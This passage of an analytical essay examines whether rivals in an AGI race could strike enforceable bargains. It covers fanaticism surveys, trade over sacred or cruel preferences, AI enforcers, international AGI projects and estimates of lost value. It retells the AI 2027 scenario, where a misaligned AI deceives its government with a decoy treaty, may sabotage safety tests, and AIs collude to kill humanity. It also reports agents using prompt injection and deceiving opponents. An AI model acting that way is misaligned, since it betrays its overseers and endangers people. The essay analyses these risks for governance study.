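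Removing careless answers was sensible, but it cut nearly two-thirds of the survey's participants, and those who remained may differ from the rest in more than how carefully they answered. Pakistan was affected most, with only 13 per cent of its participants passing the screening. There, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some may have wanted hell as a deterrent that would rarely hold anyone, while others may have clicked through the questions to express their dislike of evil. The samples are also small. If the remaining participants were split evenly between countries, each country would have about 180, and chance alone could move a figure of 20 per cent by about six points in either direction.

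Althaus has used the survey to argue about who should win the AGI race. In reply to someone who worried about the prominence of eternal punishment in Western ethics, he wrote that about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. He thinks these results, if they hold up, count against a future dominated by China.

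This is weak evidence about the rival-win value r. The researchers recruited the American and British participants in these comparisons through one website and the rest through another, and the two sites attract different people. In the American samples, 39 per cent of participants from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent from the second. Even if the difference between the countries is real, it is only a few percentage points, and public opinion may have little influence on what a victorious government does.

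The survey is better evidence that some people in every country express such wishes. A sole ruler might share them, whichever country won. A government that answered to millions of people would be less likely to act on them, because the people who wanted eternal punishment would probably be a minority. That minority could still bargain for concessions, and a plan that gave every human an equal share of the universe would give its members galaxies of their own. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes MacAskill's 2018 suggestion to divide the universe among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. If 1 per cent of those owners each built a hell, there would be 100 million hells.

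### Fanatics and conquerors

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives extreme punishment as one of several reasons for pessimism about trade with fanatics. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or about 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, fit this description. The estimate is rough because it relies mainly on surveys about support for violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old, and depends heavily on where one sets the threshold for fanaticism.

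Fanatics may see any compromise as a betrayal of their sacred values, and may punish leaders on their own side who make one. Islamist militants murdered President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, after he made peace with Israel. Yigal Amir, a Jewish extremist, murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for offering land to the Palestinians. Leaders who want to trade may therefore be unable to deliver what they promise.

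Many fanatical aims also leave nothing to trade over. No hybrid good, for example, could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. The essay calls other fanatical preferences "fussy", because they forbid almost everything other people might want to do. One strict study group in 1990s Saudi Arabia, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda, even banned the Smurfs, a children's cartoon. Someone with such views might consider a galaxy of happy digital minds an abomination, however far away.

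Fanatics may also want more resources. The essay suggests that most people with selfish aims would be happy with a galaxy or two, while moral aims tend to demand more, and a fanatic might want to rearrange every atom in the universe. It also suggests that a fanatic's promises are less believable than their threats. If people think you are evil and deserve to suffer, you can easily believe they will hurt you, but you have little reason to expect them to keep a bargain that helps you.

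History partly supports this. Hitler and Stalin made a pact and cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke it and invaded the Soviet Union. Imperial Japan treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, but it surrendered after the second atomic bomb, and its emperor kept his throne. So fanatics do sometimes make deals, especially when they are weak, but a fanatic with a decisive strategic advantage would not be weak.

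The argument matters less for the race between the United States and China than it first seems to. The essay classes only three governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together control about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. It argues that the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up in AI. The essay describes China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and suggests that its territorial aims may be limited to places it has historically claimed. A limited aim is easier to satisfy than a wish to remake the universe, although it could still harm the people of Taiwan. The greater danger is that fanatics steal an advanced model or take power in a country that already has one.

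Readers of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it is too lenient toward liberal countries. An Indonesian sociologist pointed out that the United States supported the anti-communist massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, while presenting itself as the defender of freedom. Althaus agreed that American support was horrible, but attributed it to a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. On either account, a democracy can come to see its rival as too evil to bargain with. If that happened during an AGI race, American voters might reject a deal that the Chinese government was willing to sign.

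People who simply want to conquer may be easier to deal with than fanatics. A reader of the essay objected that the Mongols had killed vast numbers of people without needing an ideology. One of its authors replied that fanatics were still the worst risk for the future. A pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and would in principle be open to moral trade and compromise. The essay similarly suggests that most cruel but self-centred people want things for themselves, so others could probably buy them off more easily than fanatics.

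This claim concerns what conquerors want, but their power also matters. The reader thought the Mongol and colonial conquests happened because one side was far stronger, and concluded that spreading power widely would be safer than hoping for benevolent rulers. A deal with a conqueror who merely lacks hatred would still face the commitment problem.

### What could satisfy each kind of hard preference

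People resist trade for different reasons, and an offer that overcomes one reason can fail to overcome another. The table lists four reasons and whether distance from the other side, a symbolic concession or a larger share of resources might help with each.

| Why the person resists | Distance | Symbolic concession | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They refuse any price for something sacred | Only if the other side doesn't want the same thing | Often | No, and it may backfire |
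| They care what happens everywhere | No | Sometimes | Only if they can use it to pay others to change |
| They want to rank above others | If they compare themselves only with neighbours | Sometimes | Only if the rival's share shrinks |
| They want others to suffer | No, it may protect the abuser | Perhaps for mild forms | No, it pays for more suffering |

People's refusal to sell what they hold sacred may be less of an obstacle after AGI than it is today. Most things people now hold sacred, such as a homeland, a shrine or a way of life, are on Earth, while nearly all resources are elsewhere. A winner who wanted as many galaxies as possible could leave these things alone while giving up almost nothing, and wouldn't need to offer the losers money for them. The hard cases are those in which both sides hold the same thing sacred. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, stands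 on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and offering either side more stars would not settle who should control it. An apology, or official recognition of the other side's claim, might at least allow talks to begin.

Caring about what happens everywhere is a different problem. Pelc contrasts this attitude with the case of two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Neither minds when the other works, so the swap satisfies both completely. People with values like these could live contentedly in separate galaxies, but someone who thinks everybody must keep the Sabbath could not be content if people in another galaxy broke it.

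Pelc expects people's moral concern to spread as they grow richer. Norwegians who once cared mainly about the rights of Norwegian workers may come to care about workers in Brazil. If he is right, the enormous wealth that AGI could bring would make people care more about what others do far away, but it would also give them more to offer in exchange. Norway already contributes to the Amazon Fund, which pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected part of its forest. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 similar deals.

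Whether such a trade is possible depends on how much the other side would have to give up to meet the demand. Suppose that, on a scale where her own victory is worth 1, a loser gets 95 per cent of what she wants for herself from a small share of the resources, but cruelty in the winner's territory takes away 0.5. Her r is 0.45, and more galaxies could add at most 0.05. If the winner could end the cruelty by giving up a thousandth of what it values, her r would rise to 0.95. A ban on torture would rule out very few uses of a galaxy, whereas requiring everybody to obey a long list of religious rules would rule out many.

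Strong feelings alone don't rule out a bargain. Althaus gives the example of someone who likes nature and would rather leave it untouched, but who might let others end the suffering of wild animals if they left the scenery alone and compensated him enough. Someone who insisted that the animals must go on suffering on every planet, whatever others offered, would be closer to a fanatic. Althaus expects altruists to own a meaningful part of the universe and to use some of it to compensate people for giving up milder preferences.

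Dominance is harder to share. If two governments each value being the leading power at 1 and being second at 0, no arrangement can give them more than 1 in total. A coin toss or taking turns would give each 0.5 on average, which is no better than an even race with no risk of disaster. Althaus thinks contests for status could become more common once nobody lacks material goods.

Such people might still accept a deal if each could lead in something different. One government could have the larger territory and the other the more admired culture, or each could be supreme in its own region of space and pay little attention to the other. A grand title or a ceremony might also help, since it takes few resources to provide, but only if the recipient cares more about prestige than about the power to command. These deals would not work for two rulers who each wanted the other's obedience, because they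 could not both have it.

Distance can be dangerous when some people want others to suffer, because it may stop the victims from escaping and anyone else from helping them. According to the fanaticism essay, advanced weapons or the vastness of space could favour defenders so heavily that even a weak regime would be safe from intervention. The essay also argues that extreme suffering on an astronomical scale would be possible even if fanatics held only 1 per cent of the accessible universe. Giving them a larger share to placate them would make the outcome worse.

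Harmless substitutes might satisfy some milder wishes for revenge. A victim's family may be content with a trial, a public confession or a monument, as long as they believe the offender has faced justice. Lifelike simulations of punishment in which no one feels anything might satisfy a person who enjoys watching punishment, but not one who thinks real pain is morally necessary. Paying people to give up such wishes could also encourage others to acquire them.

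The remaining option is to forbid the worst acts and leave everything else open to trade. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests banning acts that others regard as extremely harmful, with the rule binding both sides. People who would never be allowed to build a hell could, for example, be guaranteed that nobody would burn their holy books without a very strong reason. Symbolic concessions like this softened opposition in Israel and Palestine. The paper leaves open how anyone would enforce the ban across intergalactic space.

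## AI as negotiator and enforcer: proposals and early tests

Almost every bargain that rivals for AGI might strike, including a ban on the worst uses of distant galaxies, would need someone to enforce it. Some writers expect advanced AI to enforce such bargains. They also expect it to make deals easier to find, because millions of AI agents could compare what people want and suggest trades that human diplomats wouldn't have time to notice. Enforcement matters more to the case against racing than finding deals does, since the loser gains nothing from a deal that the winner then breaks.

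Even imperfect enforcement could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In the earlier example of two teams that doubted each other's promises to share, that risk was 45 per cent. If an AI enforcer raised each team's confidence in the other's promise from 50 to 95 per cent, the rival-win value r would rise from 0.45 to about 0.86 and the risk would fall to about 14 per cent. This calculation does not include the risk that the enforcer is misaligned.

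### How an AI could hold both sides to a deal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Two rivals who wanted a lasting bargain could jointly build AI systems to carry it out, inspect them, and then give them enough power to resist either side.

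Signatories to an ordinary treaty can argue about what its text means in circumstances nobody foresaw. An AGI could store the parties' intentions in far more detail and judge each new case. Error correction would keep the stored information intact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

The AI must also keep following those terms, even though learning about the world might gradually change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its verdict. It could also brief several copies differently and take a majority vote. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But voting doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

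Finally, the institution has to survive opposition. *AGI and Lock-in* supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. The institution could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into uninhabited space. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this is feasible, and they warn that the same methods could preserve badly chosen values.

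A bargain between the United States and China would need at least four things to work this way:

- A solution to the alignment problem, so that the AI really tries to carry out the agreement. Nobody has one yet.
- Inspection by both sides, so that each can rule out a hidden loyalty to the other.
- Secure hardware, so that the AI they approved is the one that runs, and neither side keeps enough secret chips to overpower it.
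- Agreement before either side has a decisive strategic advantage.

The first condition need not hold with certainty. Let q be the probability that a race ends in disaster and k the probability that the jointly built enforcer is misaligned and takes everything. Two parties with linear preferences can together expect a share 1 − q of the resources from racing and 1 − k from the deal, so some division is better for both whenever k is smaller than q. In the earlier race, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster and odds of 80 to 20, both parties gain from using an enforcer with a 10 per cent risk if the deal gives the leader between about 71 and 82 per cent of the resources. If the enforcer's risk is also 20 per cent, no division is better for both.

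A less drastic design lets each country keep its own AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. A military or trading agent of this kind would itself refuse such an order, so the other country wouldn't have to wait for a court or threaten retaliation. According to the article, this might ease three difficulties: monitoring that exposes military secrets, promises to share benefits that a country may later regret, and AI agents that exploit loopholes.

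These agents would bind a government only if it used no others. A government that secretly ran a second set without the restriction could order them to do whatever the first set refused. The other side would therefore still have to know what was running on most of its rival's chips.

### The bargain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an AI-enforced bargain step by step. It is a forecast written as a story, so it provides no evidence that such a bargain would work. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It splits into two endings when OpenBrain must decide how to respond to signs that its best AI is misaligned.

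In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts that AI down and builds more transparent ones. The company loses its lead, but the American government sells it most of the computing power of its domestic competitors, leaving OpenBrain with five times as much as DeepCent. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get a deal. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. They agree on none of these, because neither government is sure it could catch the other cheating and neither wants to look as if it gave in.

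The two countries' superintelligences reach a deal after the diplomats fail to. The American one, Safer-4, is loyal to its masters, but the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would gladly betray the country in return for resources. Since the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of space.

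Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, that must put enforcing their treaty ahead of any later orders. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by stopping halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat its own machines.

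DeepCent-2 shows its government only a decoy treaty, which seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. In 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and elections follow.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect AI. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans see no reason to stop while they are winning. By 2029 both countries have misaligned superintelligences and huge arsenals. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a common successor, again called Consensus-1, that would help both nations flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs, which wanted to avoid fighting each other, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

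| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | Loyal | Misaligned |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Parties to the real bargain | The American side and the Chinese AI | The two AIs |
| Result for the American government | Most of space | Destruction |
| Result for the Chinese government | Overthrow | Destruction |

Consensus-1 faithfully enforces the real bargain in both endings, but whom the negotiators represent differs. Perfect enforcement makes a disloyal negotiator more dangerous because nobody can undo the deal afterwards. If each country's AI independently had an 80 per cent chance of being loyal, there would be only a 64 per cent chance that both were loyal, a 32 per cent chance that just one was, and a 4 per cent chance that neither was. If the two countries used similar training methods, their AIs might fail together, and the chance that neither was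 loyal could be as high as 20 per cent.

The slowdown ending also shows how inspection could fail. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and instead runs some American-designed tests in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, but it is already in charge of security there and may have sabotaged the tests. Inspection would be more likely to work if both countries built and agreed on the tools before handing security to an AI that might want to deceive them.

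### A nightwatchman in every colony

A treaty between two countries on Earth doesn't bind the colonies their descendants set up millions of light-years away. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence to police the colony it founds. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

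Punishment from outside would come too late. News of a crime might take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies, whose inhabitants might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish the criminals. The nightwatchman would therefore hold a decisive strategic advantage inside each colony and stop forbidden acts before they happened. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it.

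The proposal would mainly prohibit three kinds of harm. Colonists might seize other people's resources, or burn up whole stars in a race to claim more. They might destroy everyone within reach, for example by triggering vacuum decay, if physics allows it. They might also create suffering on an astronomical scale, as owners who want to build hells would. Apart from these prohibitions, each colony could govern itself.

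A nightwatchman could also make moral trade possible over great distances. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to create hedonium for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy and promises to run simulated copies of Earl in return. Earl can't tell from Earth what Andy's computers are doing, so if Andy cheats, Earl may waste two million years of effort before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect the computers from the first day and make Andy keep his side of the deal. It could also collect taxes for moral public goods, so nobody could free-ride.

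The reliability required is extreme. Forethought describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. If even 10¹⁵ systems (a billion times a million) each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand would. This is a good argument for some kind of enforcement, but the enforcers would need to be just as reliable.

If all the nightwatchmen shared one design with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all of them failed. With 100 independent designs, each with the same chance of a flaw, total failure would be almost impossible, but there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one design was faulty. Variety therefore helps against hells, because one failure would ruin only part of the universe, but it is dangerous if a single colony could destroy everything.

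A nightwatchman would restrict people's freedom considerably. It would have to detect any attempt to build a superweapon, launch an unauthorised probe or disable the nightwatchman itself, which might mean watching every large industrial site and auditing how people used their computers. Forethought accepts that some people would value such a future less because it conflicts with their ideas of privacy and self-determination. It suggests narrow rules, lighter checks for lesser offences such as tax evasion, and perhaps an end date. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, though nothing would then prevent the creation of new hells.

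A bad set of rules might also become permanent. Rules that are hard to change could block moral progress, but making them easy to change could let someone corrupt them. The authors say no government today should have this power. They would probably oppose their own proposal unless a nightwatchman could be guaranteed to enforce only the narrow code.

The nightwatchmen would enforce whatever division of the galaxies people had agreed on by the time the first probes left, but a country that had already won the AGI race could write their code alone. A related essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, gives an example of a concession that rivals might demand. It proposes a superintelligence that would keep the peace on Earth and prevent competing superintelligences. To bring China in, the author would reluctantly consider an exception that allowed an invasion of Taiwan.

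### Sharing control or proceeds before the race is decided

Other proposals would start before anyone has superintelligence, while ordinary institutions still have some power over the developers. William MacAskill sketches a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which he presents as work in progress that he doesn't plan to continue. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

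Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and forbid their own firms to train the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that refrained from training frontier models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale.

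Votes would follow equity, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic goals and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four of the other founders, could block a major decision. If all nine founders agreed, their 67 per cent of the votes would be just enough to overrule everyone else.

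Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The model would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. They give the weaker partners some power of their own, which a promise of money would not. But the measures would stop working if a superintelligence helped its American operators build a copy elsewhere.

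China could join later by buying equity. If it stayed out but remained in good standing, it would get cheap access to some models, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a small stake. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population, which would give China about 0.9 per cent of the total. If the same share applied to cosmic resources, it would nearly satisfy a Chinese party that wants no more than 1 per cent, but would be worth very little to one with linear preferences. MacAskill's draft treaty promises such countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define a fair share.

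The arrangement would also be temporary, and the members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill wants this so that major decisions aren't fixed too early, but the record of civil-war settlements suggests that power-sharing with an end date can be worse than no power-sharing. The weaker members would have to renegotiate just when their kill switches might no longer matter. The project would also speed up AI at first, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts this in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

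*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more private companies build AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. People and governments in rival countries could then profit from the winner's success. Bostrom's older idea, the windfall clause, would also benefit people who owned no shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) developed it into a proposed contract.

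| Design | Who gets the proceeds | Who controls the AI | Who enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AGI project | Member countries and investors, with 10% for all countries in good standing | Founding countries, with the United States strongest | Founders, through kill switches and divided models |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders anywhere | Companies, under government rules | Courts and company law, mainly in the host country |
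| Windfall clause | The public, from profits above a very high ceiling | The company that signed | Courts, under contract law |

Shares and windfall contracts could reduce companies' incentive to race, because companies can't normally ignore a court. They offer much less to a rival state, because the host government could seize the company or change the law. If that government also controlled superintelligence, foreign shareholders would have no way to resist. Neither design counts as power-sharing under Meng and colleagues' definition, because both share only wealth.

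### Plans for a slowdown and official efforts

A slowdown would give rivals more time to negotiate any of these arrangements. The AI Futures Project now recommends one in *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries advancing cautiously over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

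According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first locate almost all of their chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each would send auditors to the other's sites to install monitoring technology, which would take another one to two years to develop. Other auditors would follow new chips from the factories to the licensed sites. The United States could then account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would be slow, but would matter more the longer the legitimate projects held back.

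Verification makes more deals enforceable, but Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it doesn't settle who keeps the lead or how the parties divide the gains. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

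Governments have so far attempted much less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their 2026 summit in Beijing. A commentary from Fudan University says the meeting mattered more for keeping a dialogue going than for any immediate breakthrough. The White House accord of September 2026 covers only American companies.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It could help countries get used to the inspections that a larger bargain needs, but those four subjects don't include how rivals would divide control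 or resources.

### Tests of present-day AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* reports the largest test of AI negotiators so far, a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2025). Contestants wrote and revised instructions for agents based on language models, which then bargained with one another in more than 120,000 negotiations over several scenarios. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which helped them most where the two sides had different priorities and could both gain from a trade. But when agents reached a deal, dominant ones tended to take a larger share of it.

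Those results resemble what researchers find among people, but the agents also had tactics that human negotiators lack. Some used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other side's AI follows them. A country that let an AI negotiate over AGI would need to be sure that its rival couldn't use prompt injection to make the AI reveal the worst terms the country would accept.

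The competition tested whether agents could find deals, and other research examines whether they could make credible promises. In a simple example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each instead submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves, a player can submit one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The opponent gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so both cooperate without an outside enforcer.

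That program is fragile, because a single extra space in the opponent's code would make it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents programs that instead cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which each side can read the other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, while others exploited or deceived their opponents. Reading the other side's code therefore makes honest cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The method also depends on programs being short enough for another program to work out what they will do. Modern AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions, so two countries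 that exchanged complete copies of their models might still not know what either model would do.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (November 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. This gives some support for using a jointly built AI such as Consensus-1 rather than separate national negotiators. But the simulated users didn't have to agree on who would build the shared agent or worry that it secretly favoured someone else, and these would be the hardest problems for rival governments.

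These experiments reveal little about superintelligence. The agents bargained over small or imaginary stakes and had no armies, no control over their own data centres and no chance to seize what they were negotiating about. An agent that keeps its word in these conditions might break it when betrayal could win everything. In a more relevant test, two teams that distrust each other would build one AI together, one team would secretly train it to favour them, and researchers would measure how often the other team found out.

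## Estimates of what is lost to a human rival and to misaligned AI

The value of a bargain with a rival depends on what a party would lose without one. A few people have published guesses about this loss. Most of them work on AI safety and care about using cosmic resources as well as possible. Their figures use different scales, so most can't go directly into the formula for how much misalignment risk a party should accept to win.

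### Guesses about human and AI control

In an online discussion of whether a future under misaligned AI would be worth anything, one commenter compared other outcomes with a future under their own control. They guessed that control by humans in general would lose about a third of that future's value, and that a misaligned AI that had taken power would achieve only about a ninth of it. Both guesses leave out trade, and the commenter had very little confidence in either.

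The commenter expects many people to reach similar values on reflection, especially those who want to use vast resources at all. People who never reflect may not care much about distant galaxies, so more than half of the resources under human control might go to causes that careful reflection supports. An AI that has seized power is less promising, because its makers evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it. Another participant thought AI control might be worse on average than an empty universe, partly because on some ethical views, preventing suffering comes first. So people disagree even on whether m is positive.

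Measured against ruling the universe oneself, these guesses seem to make r about 0.67 and m about 0.11. But when someone wants their country to win a race, victory would usually put other humans, their own government, in control. If that is also worth two thirds as much as ruling personally, a rival's victory is worth just as much as their own side's, so r is 1 and m is about 0.17.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, are less optimistic about human control. Both work at Redwood Research, which tries to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt rates the best future he could choose after long thought as 1, and a universe full of paperclips as 0. If humans stay in control and remain sane, and countries about as democratic as France own most cosmic resources, he expects the future to achieve 10 to 20 per cent of the possible value. He thinks people would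 lose much of the rest by not thinking hard about how to use the resources, and some through disagreements that reflection wouldn't settle.

This isn't an estimate of r either. If both rivals were democracies of this kind, each victory would be worth about 0.15 and r would again be 1, and Greenblatt gives no figure for a victorious dictatorship. He does rank the main causes of variation in how well the future could go: how the people in control make decisions, then misalignment, then who those people are, though he is unsure about the order of the last two. Buck Shlegeris ranks which humans are in control last of four factors. Both rankings suggest that Greenblatt and Shlegeris would lose less from a change of human rulers than from rulers who decided carelessly.

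A low estimate of the future's value under ordinary human control can make enormous gambles look attractive. In Greenblatt's example, a 5 per cent risk of AI takeover and a future otherwise worth 10 per cent of the maximum give an expected value of 0.095. An 80 per cent risk of takeover and a future otherwise worth 50 per cent give 0.10. Greenblatt finds the second option repugnant even though its expected value is higher. *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* makes a similar calculation, in which a future based on normal human values has little value compared with a utilitarian utopia. Someone who accepted this would have an r near zero only if they expected their own side, but not the rival, to build the utopia.

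In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value on average, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. Because the new estimate is an average over everyone who might end up in control, it is compatible with almost any r. If two rivals are equally likely to win, an average of 7.5 per cent could mean that either victory is worth 7.5 per cent, so r is 1, or that one side's victory is worth 15 per cent and the other's is worth nothing.

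### Whether humans would agree and AIs would not

People who expect r to be much higher than m often assume that humans would come to share values if they reflected under good conditions, while AIs would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this assumption with two alternatives. The table shows what each would mean for someone who wants cosmic resources put to the best possible use.

| Who would reach similar values | Future under a human rival | Future under misaligned AI |
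|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Nearly worthless | Nearly worthless |
| Humans, but generally not AIs or aliens | Valuable | Nearly worthless |
| Many humans, AIs and aliens | Possibly valuable | Possibly valuable |

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would agree on the best futures while AIs would not. If only a very narrow range of futures is best, shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to it. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and if nothing outside their minds determines the answer, there is little reason to expect them to agree. Better arguments for the correct view might bring them together, or good experiences might have a quality that makes anyone who has them recognise their value. But AIs could respond to the same arguments and perhaps have the same experiences.

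This weakens the contrast that the case against racing relies on. If r and m are equal, the acceptable risk in the earlier example of a level race is 1.8 percentage points per point of winning probability, whatever their shared value. That value still affects the stakes, because at 0.9 the party has a tenth as much to lose from either outcome as at 0.

If almost nobody would agree on reflection, a citizen's own government would also waste nearly all of the future's value by that citizen's standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether this is a reason to seek personal power. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. On their assumptions, this raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. They think the same person could do more good by making survival or a better future slightly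 more likely in a world where many beings would agree. This is a good reason for an individual not to seek power, but it applies less to a government with an even chance of gaining control of everything.

The argument also concerns people who want the best possible use of every galaxy. Someone who mainly wants a long and happy life needs much less agreement with a rival. A human rival would probably understand that wish and could grant it using few resources, even if the two would never agree about what to build in other galaxies.

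Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish much more sharply between humans and AI. Greenblatt has heard that they expect humanity to realise most of the achievable value if it avoids an AI takeover. The argument for this contrast is that human and AI values have different origins. Humans evolved in groups, where caring about others often helped them, while developers train AI mainly to be capable. The resulting AI might fill the galaxies with simple structures that have no experiences. On this view, humanity should eventually build superintelligence, but only if humans can direct it, because unaided human minds would miss most of what is possible.

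The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this contrast in *An even deeper atheism*. He quotes Soares's prediction that the first AI minds will be messy collections of connected parts, whose goals will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds are like this too. Two utilitarians might settle on slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure (hedonium-1 and hedonium-2), and each might then regard the other's universe as nearly worthless. If every small difference in values is fatal, a person should distrust all other humans and even their own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book.

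Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that made paperclips, and he doubts several assumptions behind such extreme distrust. Human values might be close enough for r to be high while AI values are too far away for m to be high. But showing this would require knowing how quickly value falls as two sets of values move apart, and nobody has measured that. Carlsmith would prefer not to depend on the answer. People already live together without trusting anyone with absolute power, so he treats the danger as partly a problem of keeping power balanced. A balance among AIs with worthless aims would not be enough, because people with good aims would still need the strength to protect themselves.

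### Takeover by a person and takeover by an AI

Some writers doubt that m is lower than r. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares an AI seizing the world with a person or small group using AI to do so, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

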